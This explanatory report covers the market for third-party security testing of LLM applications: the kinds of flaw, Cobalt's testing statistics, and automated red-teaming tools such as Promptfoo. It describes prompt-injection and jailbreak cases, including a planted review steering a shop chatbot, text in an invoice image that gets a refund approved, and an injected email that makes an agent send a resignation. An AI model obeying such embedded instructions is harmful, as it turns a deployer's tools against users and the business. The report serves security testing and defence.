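# The market for third-party security testing of LLM applications

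## What is tested in an LLM application, and who can test it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and generates more of it. Most people use LLMs through products called LLM applications, which companies build by adding instructions, data sources, connections to other systems and a web page to a model. The deployer is the organisation that offers the application to users, whether or not it built the model. In third-party security testing, people outside the deployer attack the application with the deployer's permission and report the flaws they find.

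Companies have hired outsiders to attack their ordinary software for decades. LLM applications introduced kinds of flaws that the older methods did not cover, and consultancies, software vendors, bounty platforms and certifying bodies now sell tests for them. The risk consultancy Kroll, for example, reports in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) that it carried out more than 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025.

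### A shop's chatbot and its parts

An online shop with forty staff is an example of a small deployer, which has fewer than 250 staff and usually no security team of its own. Its support chatbot might answer questions using product pages and customer reviews, look up orders and issue refunds. Because such a chatbot can take actions through tools, it also counts as an AI agent.

When a customer types "Has my kettle shipped?", the message first reaches ordinary web software (the chat window, the login page and the server behind them). That software assembles a prompt, which is the full text that the model will receive. The prompt starts with the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the customer does not normally see, such as "refund only orders less than 30 days old". The software then adds retrieved content, in this case the kettle's product page and a few reviews, followed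 by the customer's message. The model's output may be a reply or a request to use a tool, such as the order lookup. If it is a lookup request, the web software runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The customer then reads that the kettle shipped on Tuesday.

Several companies control these parts. An AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model and decides when to change it. The shop writes the system prompt and the product pages, and its customers write the reviews. The lookup tool queries an order database that a software company may host, and the refund tool connects to a payment company's systems. A web agency or chatbot vendor may have written the software that connects these parts. Kroll describes a retail client in nearly the same position. A third party was building the client's chatbot, which connected to customer records in Salesforce,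 and the client needed the guardrails checked before launch.

A third-party tester normally does not test the model itself. *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026), from the German security firm cirosec, covers only applications that call a model bought from a supplier, because testing the model takes different methods and expertise. The firm's testers attack the web interface, the way the model processes the text it receives, and the tools.

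### The flaws that testers look for

Testers commonly sort their findings by the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, released the current edition on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

Prompt injection is first on the list. The term covers any text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types that text. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules and answer in rhyme, and it does. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes the mechanism as appending user instructions to higher-trust instructions, such as those in the system prompt.

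In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. For example, someone reviewing a kettle adds a line telling any AI to recommend a particular teapot. The next customer who asks about kettles gets a recommendation for the teapot, despite having typed nothing unusual. Attackers can also hide instructions in an image. Kroll's testers laid text over a picture of an invoice, and a retailer's refund system approved the refund immediately, without the manual review.

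A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a model trained not to insult people might insult a customer who asks it to play a rude pirate. That customer got around a rule set by the AI developer, while the customer who wanted rhymes got around one set by the shop.

Data leakage appears on the OWASP list as sensitive information disclosure. For example, a tester asks the shop's chatbot about "the last order", and it prints the first name of a made-up customer from someone else's test account. Deployers sometimes try to prevent this by forbidding it in the system prompt, but OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* warns that the model may not follow the instruction and that prompt injection can bypass it.

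Insecure handling of model output is a fault in the software around the model. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient checking of the output before it reaches other components. A tester can check for it by asking the chatbot for web code that turns the page pink. If the page changes color, the software is running the code instead of displaying it as text. Attackers can use the same fault to steal data. cirosec describes an application whose settings let its pages load images from an attacker's server. An injected prompt could make the model write an image link containing customers' email addresses, and the browser would send those addresses to the attacker when it loaded the image. Testers of conventional websites usually rate such a permissive image setting as minor.

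The last flaw is excessive permissions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces it to tools with functions the application does not need, tools with more access than they need, and actions that go ahead without anyone's approval. The shop's lookup tool only has to read orders. If it connects to the database with an account that can also edit them, a tester can ask the chatbot to change the gift note on a test order to "hello" and see the note change. cirosec often finds tools that share one powerful login for all users, so a successful injection can reach records the user has no right to see.

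The remaining entries matter less for the shop. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full 2026 order. Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency are the top three. Supply chain risks (tampered models or data from other companies) are fourth, followed by data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (running up the deployer's computing bill) and misinformation. Hidden context exposure, which covers attackers reading the system prompt and similar material, is eighth. Weaknesses in the search index behind retrieved content are ninth, and improper output handling is tenth.

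A flaw's rank in the OWASP list depends more on practitioners' votes than on how often the flaw turns up. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, votes carry three-quarters of the weight and incident data one-quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On those records alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams fight prompt injection hard and fewer clean cases reach the databases as a result. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if the databases mostly catalogued flaws in named software products and seldom recorded an attack that works on one company's chatbot. The records of testing firms such as Cobalt are a better source for frequencies.

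### Why these flaws differ from ordinary bugs

An attack on an LLM application can fail nine times and work on the tenth, because a model usually picks each next word with some randomness. A faulty password check, by contrast, usually fails the same way every time. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published prompt injection figures in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since superseded. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

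If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.822ⁿ, or about 86% after ten. The measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so the attempts cannot have been independent. Presumably some attacks nearly always fail and others soon work. A tester therefore learns little from trying an attack once and failing, and even 200 tries of the same attack may miss a different one that works at once. The result in the coding environment also means that a model's score in one product is weak evidence of its score in another.

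Prompt injection is also harder to fix than SQL injection, an older problem. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the two. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the reviews and the customer's message as one sequence, and predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all of them. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to the system prompt or by marking the reviews as data, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT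 Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its browser agent, also calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although the company would have good commercial reasons to say otherwise.

The deployer can limit the damage. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. People who write reviews cannot issue refunds, so the shop's chatbot should not be able to issue one while reviews are in its prompt. Ordinary code can enforce this, cap refunds, or send large ones to a member of staff. The deployer can fix excessive permissions. If the shop removes the lookup tool's editing rights, no wording in a review will restore them. A test report on an LLM application therefore mixes flaws that the deployer can fix with flaws whose damage it can only limit, which complicates any count of how many it has "fixed".

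The AI developer may also change the model even if the shop changes nothing. NIST cautions that evaluations measure vulnerabilities at one moment, and that new attacks, further training data or greater capability can alter the result. Updates often help. OpenAI, for example, retrained its Atlas agent against attacks it had discovered and gave all users the new version. But a newer model can do worse than an older one on some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its new model, Mythos 5, scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use, while achieving the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. These are aggregate scores, so only a retest can show whether a particular trick works again on a particular chatbot.

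### Who can do the testing

In a penetration test, hired testers attack a system for a limited time, within an agreed scope, and write a report. Much of the work is manual. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* explains that the security firm first finds out what the model takes in and which other systems it interacts with, then tries to extract confidential data, trigger unauthorised actions and plant instructions in content the model will read. The firm's report covers root causes as well as individual flaws. Testers rate each flaw, and a serious finding is one they rate high or critical.

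Red teaming is a broader term for adversarial testing, by people or software, that often covers harmful behaviour as well as security. In the automated version that NIST describes, one model writes attacks, a second is the target and a third judges whether the attack worked. OpenAI built a more elaborate system for Atlas. Its attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of what the browser agent would have done. The model then revises the injection and repeats the process several times before producing a final version. One attack it found was an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Such software can rerun its attacks after every model update, which would be expensive with human testers. The shop could not reproduce OpenAI's set-up because the attacking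 model reads reasoning traces that OpenAI does not disclose to outsiders.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Somebody has to do the triage, which means sorting the reports into valid, duplicate and worthless and rating the valid ones. A certificate is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Its close relative is the SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service company's security controls. The four forms put the money and the information in different hands:

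| Form | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | What triggers payment | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Usually the deployer | The deployer | The agreed work, whatever the testers find | The deployer, which may show the report to customers |
| Automated red teaming | The deployer or AI developer that runs it | The same company, by picking or building the tool | A software licence or computing time | The company that runs it |
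| Bug bounty | The company that makes the offer | Outsiders put themselves forward, within the company's rules | Each valid flaw | The company and the finder; the public if the company allows it |
| Certificate | The company that wants it | Usually that company, from a set of approved bodies | The assessment | Anyone can see the certificate; few see the detailed findings |

Demand for security testing is affected by information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot easily check. The economist George Akerlof described the consequences in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. A shop choosing between two chatbot vendors has a similar problem. Both vendors promise security, and the shop cannot see which has tested its product, so the vendor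 that spent money on testing has trouble charging more. A certificate or a shared test report can reduce this asymmetry if the shop has reason to trust it. The quality of the testing is also hard to judge, because a report with no serious findings may come from a secure chatbot or from a careless tester.

An externality is a cost of someone's decision that falls on people who had no part in it. If an attacker tricks the chatbot into paying false refunds, the shop loses its own money, but if the chatbot leaks home addresses, most of the harm falls on customers. Suppose a leak has a 10% chance of happening this year and would cost the shop $5,000 and its customers $50,000 in total, and a $3,000 test would prevent it. The test is worth $5,500 to the shop and its customers together (10% of $55,000) but only $500 to the shop, so it makes sense for the shop not to buy it. Fines, lawsuits and contract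 terms can shift part of the customers' loss back to the shop. In this example, they would have to shift at least half of it, $25,000, before the test paid for itself.

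## Penetration tests: what Cobalt's records show

The $3,000 price in the shop's example was invented. Real prices are hard to find, and so are results, because test reports are normally confidential. Cobalt, a San Francisco company that sells tests through an online platform, does publish yearly statistics on the flaws its testers find and the share that customers fix. It carries out over 5,000 tests a year, according to its *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025).

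### Buying a test

Many companies buy a test because someone else wants to see the result. Cobalt's *Pentest Types* distinguishes agile tests, which check one part of a product, such as a new feature, from comprehensive tests, which cover a broad area and end in a report for outsiders. The uses it lists for a comprehensive test include SOC 2 and other audits, due diligence before a merger, and proof of security for a third party. Cobalt's *Software Services* tells prospective buyers that large business customers now require evidence of a test before they close a deal. A software company selling to such a customer needs the report in time for the sale, and the customer may never ask whether the flaws in it were fixed.

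The buyer first chooses one of Cobalt's three levels of test for LLM applications. The narrowest covers only prompt injection and suits simple chatbots. The middle level is for standalone applications and adds the other OWASP categories and the web software that exchanges data with the model. The broadest is for applications that retrieve content from documents or databases, and also covers the search index and the controls on who can read what. The kettle shop would need the broadest level because its chatbot reads product pages and reviews. A test for prompt injection alone might show that a review can steer the chatbot but miss that the lookup tool can edit orders.

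The customer has to supply architecture diagrams for the two broader levels, and for the broadest it must also explain how documents enter the database and who has access to them. A shop that bought its chatbot from an agency would probably have to ask the agency for this information. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also tells buyers to consider whether they use a model through an established provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, since the provider then takes on part of the security work.

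A Cobalt test can start one to three working days after the customer submits the scope. Cobalt measures the work in credits, each equal to eight hours of testing. An agile test of three or four credits runs for one week, while larger agile tests and all comprehensive tests run for two. Other firms arrange more of this manually. PTP (2026), which offers its services on a British government marketplace, starts with an introductory call and then draws up a scope of works. Cobalt claims that traditional firms average six to eight weeks from scoping to the first finding, though these firms are its competitors.

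Cobalt does not publish a price per credit. Penetrify's *Cobalt.io Pricing, Explained* (2026) cites procurement platforms for a figure of around $1,800. At that rate, a one-week test would cost $5,400 to $7,200, and a two-week agile test at least $9,000. But Cobalt sells credits in annual packages, so a company that wants a single small test may have to buy more credits than it needs. Synack's *Cobalt.io Pricing* (2026) puts the typical bill at $15,000 to $40,000 a year. Penetrify and Synack both compete with Cobalt, so these figures are rough guides at best.

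Cobalt's *Pricing* lists only one price, a promotional $3,500 for an "autonomous" test of a web application, which the customer must complete by 31 December 2026. AI systems do much of the work in that test, under a human tester's direction. Cobalt sells tests of LLM applications separately and offered them at 40% off in the last months of 2025 (Cobalt, 2025).

### From the first prompt to the retest

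Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies* sets out an order of work much like TrustedSec's. Testers first map the application's inputs and connections, then send ambiguous, leading or off-topic prompts to find its limits. For this they often use a proxy, a program that lets them read and change the messages between the browser and the server. They then work through the OWASP categories and try to use each weakness to cause a real effect.

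Much of this testing takes patience. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) describes a test of a tool that analysed financial data. The model refused when a tester asked outright for restricted data, but it retrieved information outside its intended scope after the tester led it through a series of intermediate steps.

The report gives steps for reproducing each flaw, its likely impact and a suggested fix. An anonymised sample in Cobalt's *AI and LLM Pentest* concerns a chat application that gave each logged-in user's browser temporary credentials for the company's Amazon cloud account. The credentials should have allowed only what the chat window needed, but they also gave access to secret keys on the server and to the configuration of the company's AI agent, so any user could have impersonated the agent's server. The tester rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.6 out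 of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. The suggested fixes were to cut the permissions, replace every exposed key and search the logs for signs that someone had already used the keys.

The tester in this example needed only ordinary cloud commands and did not have to trick the model, yet Cobalt files the flaw under excessive agency. Its statistics on LLM tests therefore include many flaws that a tester of conventional websites would recognise.

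Customers can fix problems during or after the test and then ask for a retest, in which the testers recheck the changed parts. Retests are free for six or twelve months, depending on the contract.

### Which flaws turn up

Cobalt removes customers' names from its test records and gives the records to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for analysis. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings from LLM tests as serious, compared with 12% of findings from all tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) put the figures at 32% and 13%.

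Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) gives 12% as the rate for tests of everything except LLM applications, but Cyentia calculated that figure from all tests, including LLM tests. The error makes little difference. If one finding in twenty came from an LLM test, the rate for the other tests would be about 11%.

A bigger problem is that these are shares of findings, which do not show how many serious flaws an application has. A website with 25 findings, three of them serious, scores 12%. A chatbot with six findings, two of them serious, scores 33% despite having fewer serious flaws. Cobalt's figures therefore do not support its claim of a "2.7x risk multiplier".

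The breakdown by type comes from Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026). The last column of the table is the product of the first two, and the last row is the totals minus the named types.

| Type of flaw | Per 100 findings | Share rated serious | Serious flaws per 100 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6 | 34.4% | 12.9 |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2 | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2 | 28% | 1.7 |
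| Excessive agency | 4 | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| Everything else | about 41 | about 32% | about 13 |

Prompt injection is by far the most common type named, and it accounts for about 13 of the 32 serious flaws. This matches the votes of OWASP's practitioners better than it matches the incident databases, where prompt injection ranked low. But testers look for prompt injection in every LLM test, and one of Cobalt's three levels covers nothing else, which must push its share up. Cobalt classes insecure output handling as a "nuisance" and sensitive information disclosure as part of the "danger zone", although insecure output handling produces a larger number of serious flaws per 100 findings.

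Kroll also reports finding prompt injection frequently, without giving a rate. It says an injection matters most when the attacker can chain it with another weakness or use it against the application's main purpose, which may explain why Cobalt's testers gave only a third of cases a high rating. At an online pharmacy, Kroll's testers got past a filter meant to block injections and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs. In a health insurance app, they found that the personalised guidance it generated could contain malicious code capable of stealing health data.

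*State of Continuous Pentesting 2026* (2026), from Astra Security, another testing firm, covers software in general. It reports that the total number of flaws grew by 275% between 2024 and 2025, and the number of critical ones grew nearly fourfold. Part of that growth came from more testing, so the counts don't give a rate that can be compared with Cobalt's.

The summaries from Cobalt and Cyentia do not give the number of LLM tests, but the percentages in the table allow a guess at the number of findings. The smallest total that fits them all is 402, including 151 prompt injections (52 of them serious) and 16 cases of excessive agency (six serious). Some larger totals, such as 804, would fit too. If 402 is right, the 50% for plugin design and model theft, flaws that Cobalt calls "catastrophic", comes from one serious finding out of two. Six out of 16 is also weak evidence, since the true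 rate could be from about 15% to 65%. If the findings were independent, the overall 32% would be accurate to within about five percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between it and 12%.

The most common flaw may also have changed because the numbers are small. In 2024, the top finding in Cobalt's LLM tests was SQL injection, an older attack on databases, at 19.4%, while prompt injection made up 11.5%. Those percentages could come from as few as 165 findings, including 32 SQL injections and 19 prompt injections. One badly written application can contain many SQL injection flaws, so a handful of customers could have put SQL injection first.

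Cobalt argues that the 2.7-fold ratio cannot be an effect of novelty because it has held for two years. But the 2026 edition pools five years of records and Cobalt began testing LLM applications only in 2022, so the newer figure presumably includes most of the tests behind the older one. With that much overlap, the similarity of the two figures is weak evidence against a novelty effect.

### How many flaws get fixed

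As of the 2026 analysis, Cobalt's customers had fixed 38.4% of the serious findings from LLM tests, up from 21% a year earlier. Each was the lowest rate for any type of test that year. The rate for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%.

Of every 100 findings from LLM tests, about 32 are serious. Customers fix 12 of those and leave 20 open. At the earlier rate, they would have fixed seven and left 25. Across all of Cobalt's tests, about 12 of every 100 findings are serious. If customers fixed those at the API rate, they would fix nine and leave three.

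Cyentia also reports that the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings. That figure is a median across organisations, whereas the 38.4% pools all customers' findings, so the two are not comparable. The 2025 edition offers a fairer comparison. Customers fixed 69% of serious findings from all tests and 21% of those from LLM tests.

The flaws that customers did fix took 19 days in the 2025 data and 36 days in the 2026 data. Cobalt's publications differ on whether these are means or medians. The company's 2025 report on LLM security and its *The LLM Security Blind Spot* both expand MTTR as "mean time to resolve". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) also calls both figures means. But *The AI Pentesting Pulse* calls them medians, and the web page for Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* expands MTTR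 as "median time to resolve". They are probably medians, because Cyentia did the analysis and its 2025 summary uses medians for time to fix. If so, half of the flaws that customers fixed in the 2026 data took longer than 36 days, and some may have taken far longer.

Either way, the figure leaves out the 62% of serious flaws that were still open. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and recommends using the half-life instead. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) defines the half-life as the number of days it takes to fix half of all findings, counting those still open. For high-risk findings from all types of test, the half-life was 10 days among the best tenth of organisations and 249 days among the worst tenth.

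Cobalt considers the rise in median fix time from 19 to 36 days a good sign. It says customers fixed only the easy flaws in 2025 and then moved on to ones that required redesign or help from a supplier. That may be right, but pooling flaws from different years could produce the same pattern even if customers' behaviour didn't change. For example, if testers found 24 serious flaws and customers fixed five of them, after 5, 10, 19, 30 and 36 days, the fix rate would be 21% and the median time 19 days. If customers had fixed four more of those flaws a year later, each after more than 200 days, the fix rate would be 38% and the median 36 days. Cyentia would have to publish separate fix rates for the flaws found in each year to show which explanation is correct.

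The age of the findings may also affect the comparison with APIs. Cobalt has tested LLM applications for a shorter time than other software, so customers have probably had less time to deal with the average LLM finding.

### Why fixes stall

Cobalt attributes the low fix rate mainly to customers' dependence on the companies that supply their models. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the rate largely to problems inside the models, which security staff often cannot fix themselves. A deployer that rents a model cannot retrain it. It can report the flaw, wait for a new version and test again, and it can put filters and limits around the model in the meantime. The supplier, which serves many deployers, may have other priorities.

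This can explain only part of the backlog. In the example of 100 findings, 20 serious flaws were left open, but testers rated only 13 prompt injections as serious. At least seven of the open flaws must therefore be of other types, and more if customers fixed any of the serious prompt injections. Some of these other flaws may also originate in the model, but insecure output handling and excessive permissions are faults in the deployer's own software, as was the flaw in the Amazon credentials.

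The case studies in Cobalt's 2025 report on LLM security also suggest that customers can do a lot to address vulnerabilities without their supplier. In one, testers used prompt injection to extract personal data from a fraud-detection system, and the fix included restricting the model to the data fields it needed. In another, they slowed a system down by flooding it with demanding requests, and the company could respond by limiting how many it accepted. In the hardest case, testers got an AI tutor to discuss human reproduction with its school-age audience. Cobalt recommended stricter filters and a better system prompt, which make such an attack harder but not impossible.

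Cobalt also gives reasons that have more to do with management. Companies hurry to release AI features and bring in their security staff late, when there is pressure to approve the product. Many lack people who know how to fix the flaws. Some leave a flaw unfixed, consciously or not, because they doubt it will lead to a major breach or a fine. Cobalt added in 2025 that regulation was not yet pushing companies to fix AI flaws as it does elsewhere in security.

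The records may also understate what deployers have done. If the kettle shop caps refunds, the injection still works on a retest, so the finding might stay open even though the risk is smaller. Cobalt's published figures do not separate such cases from flaws that nobody has tried to address.

Across all types of test combined, small companies fix a larger share of their flaws than large ones do, and fix them faster. In the 2025 data, small companies fixed 81% of their serious findings and large organisations fixed 60%. Cyentia found a median time to fix of 27 days at organisations with 100 employees or fewer and 61 days at those with more than 5,000. A small company has fewer people to consult before it changes its software. However, the figures cover only small companies that bought a test, and these probably care more about security than most small companies.

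### Who is in the records, and who rates the flaws

All of Cobalt's customers chose to be tested, which could bias the results in either direction. A company that pays for testing may build safer software than one that never considers it. It may also be testing because its product handles bank data or because a large client insisted, in which case its flaws could do more damage than average. The records contain no untested chatbots, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

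Cobalt's testers also decide which findings are serious, and Cobalt quotes the resulting 32% on the page where it sells LLM tests. Cyentia's involvement provides some protection against arithmetic errors but little against inflated severity ratings, because the ratings are already in the data it receives. CVSS makes scoring more consistent, but testers still have to judge what an attacker could achieve. Severity also depends heavily on context. A conversation about human reproduction is a problem for the AI tutor, which is a school product, but would hardly matter in a bank's chatbot.

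The low fix rate looks less like advertising, because buyers who learn that most serious flaws stay open may question the point of testing. But the rate could be low because testers overrate how serious the flaws are. If a customer's engineers disagree with a rating, they may reasonably leave the flaw unfixed. An independent team could check this by rating a sample of the same findings without seeing Cobalt's scores.

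### The survey of security staff

Cobalt publishes its test data alongside a survey of about 450 security professionals, half of them leaders and half practitioners. Emerald Research, an outside company, conducts the survey. The answers are opinions and recollections, and Cobalt's articles often mix them with the test results.

In the 2026 survey, 19% of respondents said their organisation had experienced a security incident involving an LLM in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, so the true share could be much higher. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that the most common kind of incident, at 44%, was "shadow AI", in which staff use AI tools their employer has not approved, and that prompt injection was involved in 34%. A penetration test of a company's own chatbot would not detect an employee pasting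 financial data into an outside one.

Among executives, 57% said their organisation consistently met its own deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The test data support the practitioners. The median organisation took 39 days to fix its high-risk findings, though many set a deadline of seven days. Forty percent of respondents said their organisation tests mainly for compliance, which may help explain why managers lose interest once the report arrives.

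In 2025, 66% of survey respondents said their organisation regularly tested its AI products. The text of Cobalt's report on LLM security gives one-third as the share that do not, although the heading above it mistakenly gives one-third as the share that do. The 66% figure probably overstates coverage among deployers in general, because the survey reached only people who work in security and so missed small companies without a security team.

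## Automated testing tools: OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo is an open-source tool that automates red teaming, which makes it practical for a deployer to repeat the tests after every change to an application. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, so a model developer now owns a tool that other companies use to test its models and those of its rivals.

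### How a scan works

The user first gives the tool a target, such as the web address where the kettle shop's chatbot receives messages, and a purpose, a description of what the chatbot should and should not do. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists plugins and strategies as the other main parts. A plugin generates test inputs for one kind of flaw, such as requests for another customer's order. A strategy determines how the tool delivers those inputs, for example by wrapping each one in a prompt injection.

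The tool sends the inputs to the chatbot and saves the replies. A grader then marks each reply as a pass or a fail. Some graders are simple rules that look for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Others are language models that read the attack and the reply and decide whether the attack worked. The tool divides the number of fails by the number of attempts to get a failure rate, which researchers call the attack success rate. When an attack works, Promptfoo also analyses why and writes a new version to look for deeper flaws, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

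If the purpose reads "a support chatbot for a shop", the grader lacks the rules it needs to flag a refund on a 45-day-old order as a breach of the shop's 30-day limit. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* attributes many wrong verdicts to vague purposes. It recommends listing what each type of user may see, adding examples of good and bad replies, and correcting mistakes by hand.

### How grader errors and retries change the rate

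Suppose the tool sends 1,000 attacks to the shop's chatbot and 50 work, so the true failure rate is 5%. If the grader catches a share *s* of the successful attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless replies, the reported rate is 0.05*s* + 0.95*f*. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for penetration testing, puts *s* at roughly 90% and *f* at roughly 30% for graders that match word patterns. The table compares such a grader with a hypothetical one that has the same *s* but an *f* of only 2%.

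| False-alarm rate | Real successes flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Reported rate | Reported rate if the shop halves the real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 285 | 33% | 31.5% |
| 2% | 45 | 19 | 6.4% | 4.2% |

With the first grader, the shop would see a failure rate more than six times too high, and a repair that stopped half the attacks would barely change it. Staff checking the flagged replies would find about six false alarms for every successful attack. *Agentic Security* describes the same problem with its own tool. The tool reported many jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

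The shop could try to correct the rate by subtracting *f* and dividing by *s* − *f*. Here that gives (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 5%, which is right. But if the shop believed *f* was 28%, it would get 8% from the same scan. The correction is useful only when someone has measured the grader's errors on similar replies.

Retries also raise the attack success rate. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. If a tester makes 392 attempts and counts the target as broken when any of them works, the rate becomes 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. This can be a reasonable way to count, since real attackers also retry, but the result means little unless the report gives the number of attempts.

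Each retry is also another chance for a false alarm. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of safe replies and the tool makes 25 attempts per goal, it would report failures on about 40% of goals (1 − 0.98²⁵) for a chatbot that resisted every attack. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they were not in Anthropic's tests of Claude, so the real increase would usually be smaller.

An identical scan can produce a different number of failures each time it is run. With 100 attacks and a true failure rate of 5%, chance alone would commonly produce anything from one to nine failures.

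### Graders in practice

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested how much results from Garak, another open-source tool, depend on the grader. They graded the models' replies to about 23,000 attacks twice, once with Garak's own graders, which are mostly word-matching rules, and once with the language model Grok-4.1. The two gradings differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those.

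Erez and colleagues then used a third model to check both sets of grades in those 22 categories. Judged against that model, Garak's graders were right 72% of the time and Grok was right 89% of the time. The third model agreed with a human on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. Garak's rules did better than Grok in four of the categories, so the most accurate scan combined the two. Using Grok for everything added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

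Promptfoo grades with a language model by default, so its errors are probably closer to Grok's than to those of Garak's rules. But language models are also unreliable on harder cases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers judged that 78% of the 6,642 replies one such grader had flagged as harmful were harmless. Four other graders did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these replies. Graders would do better in an ordinary scan, because this sample leaves out every reply that the first grader passed, including most of the plain refusals.

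*What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) included refusals among the 1,040 replies it tested, which came from two older Llama models. Eight graders assessed the replies and all agreed on 928. Their disagreement over the other 112 was enough to move Llama 3's failure rate between 1.9% and 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation service rated Llama 3 as the weaker model, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama 2, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another grader put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, although that gap could be chance. The human annotator, who was one of the researchers, found little difference between the models.

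A scan is therefore more useful for finding suspicious replies for a person to read than for producing a score. A difference of a few points between two models, or between this month's scan and last month's, may come entirely from the grader. According to Promptfoo's documentation, the default grader is gpt-5, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 11 December 2026. Anyone who changes grader will have to regrade old replies before comparing them with new results.

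### From side project to OpenAI product

Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading LLM engineering at Discord, because existing security scanners could not test for prompt injection. He and Michael D'Angelo turned it into a company in 2024. The core tool is free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, and the company sold an enterprise version. It raised about $23 million and grew to 23 staff.

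OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. Two other outlets cited conflicting valuations from the data company PitchBook. Kovacs's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million after an $18.4 million funding round in July 2025, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives about $119 million. The difference is too large to be explained by whether the valuations include the money raised in that round, and neither figure is the price OpenAI paid.

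OpenAI wanted the technology for Frontier, a platform it had launched a month earlier for companies that build and run AI agents. Early customers included Uber and State Farm. Frontier gives agents access to customer records, internal ticketing tools and other working systems, so a successful prompt injection could do far more damage than in a chatbot that only answers questions. OpenAI said it would build tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks and tool misuse into the platform, along with records that customers can use for compliance.

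OpenAI now also sells a managed service to large customers. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes the service without mentioning Frontier, and recommends Promptfoo to developers who want an open-source tool.

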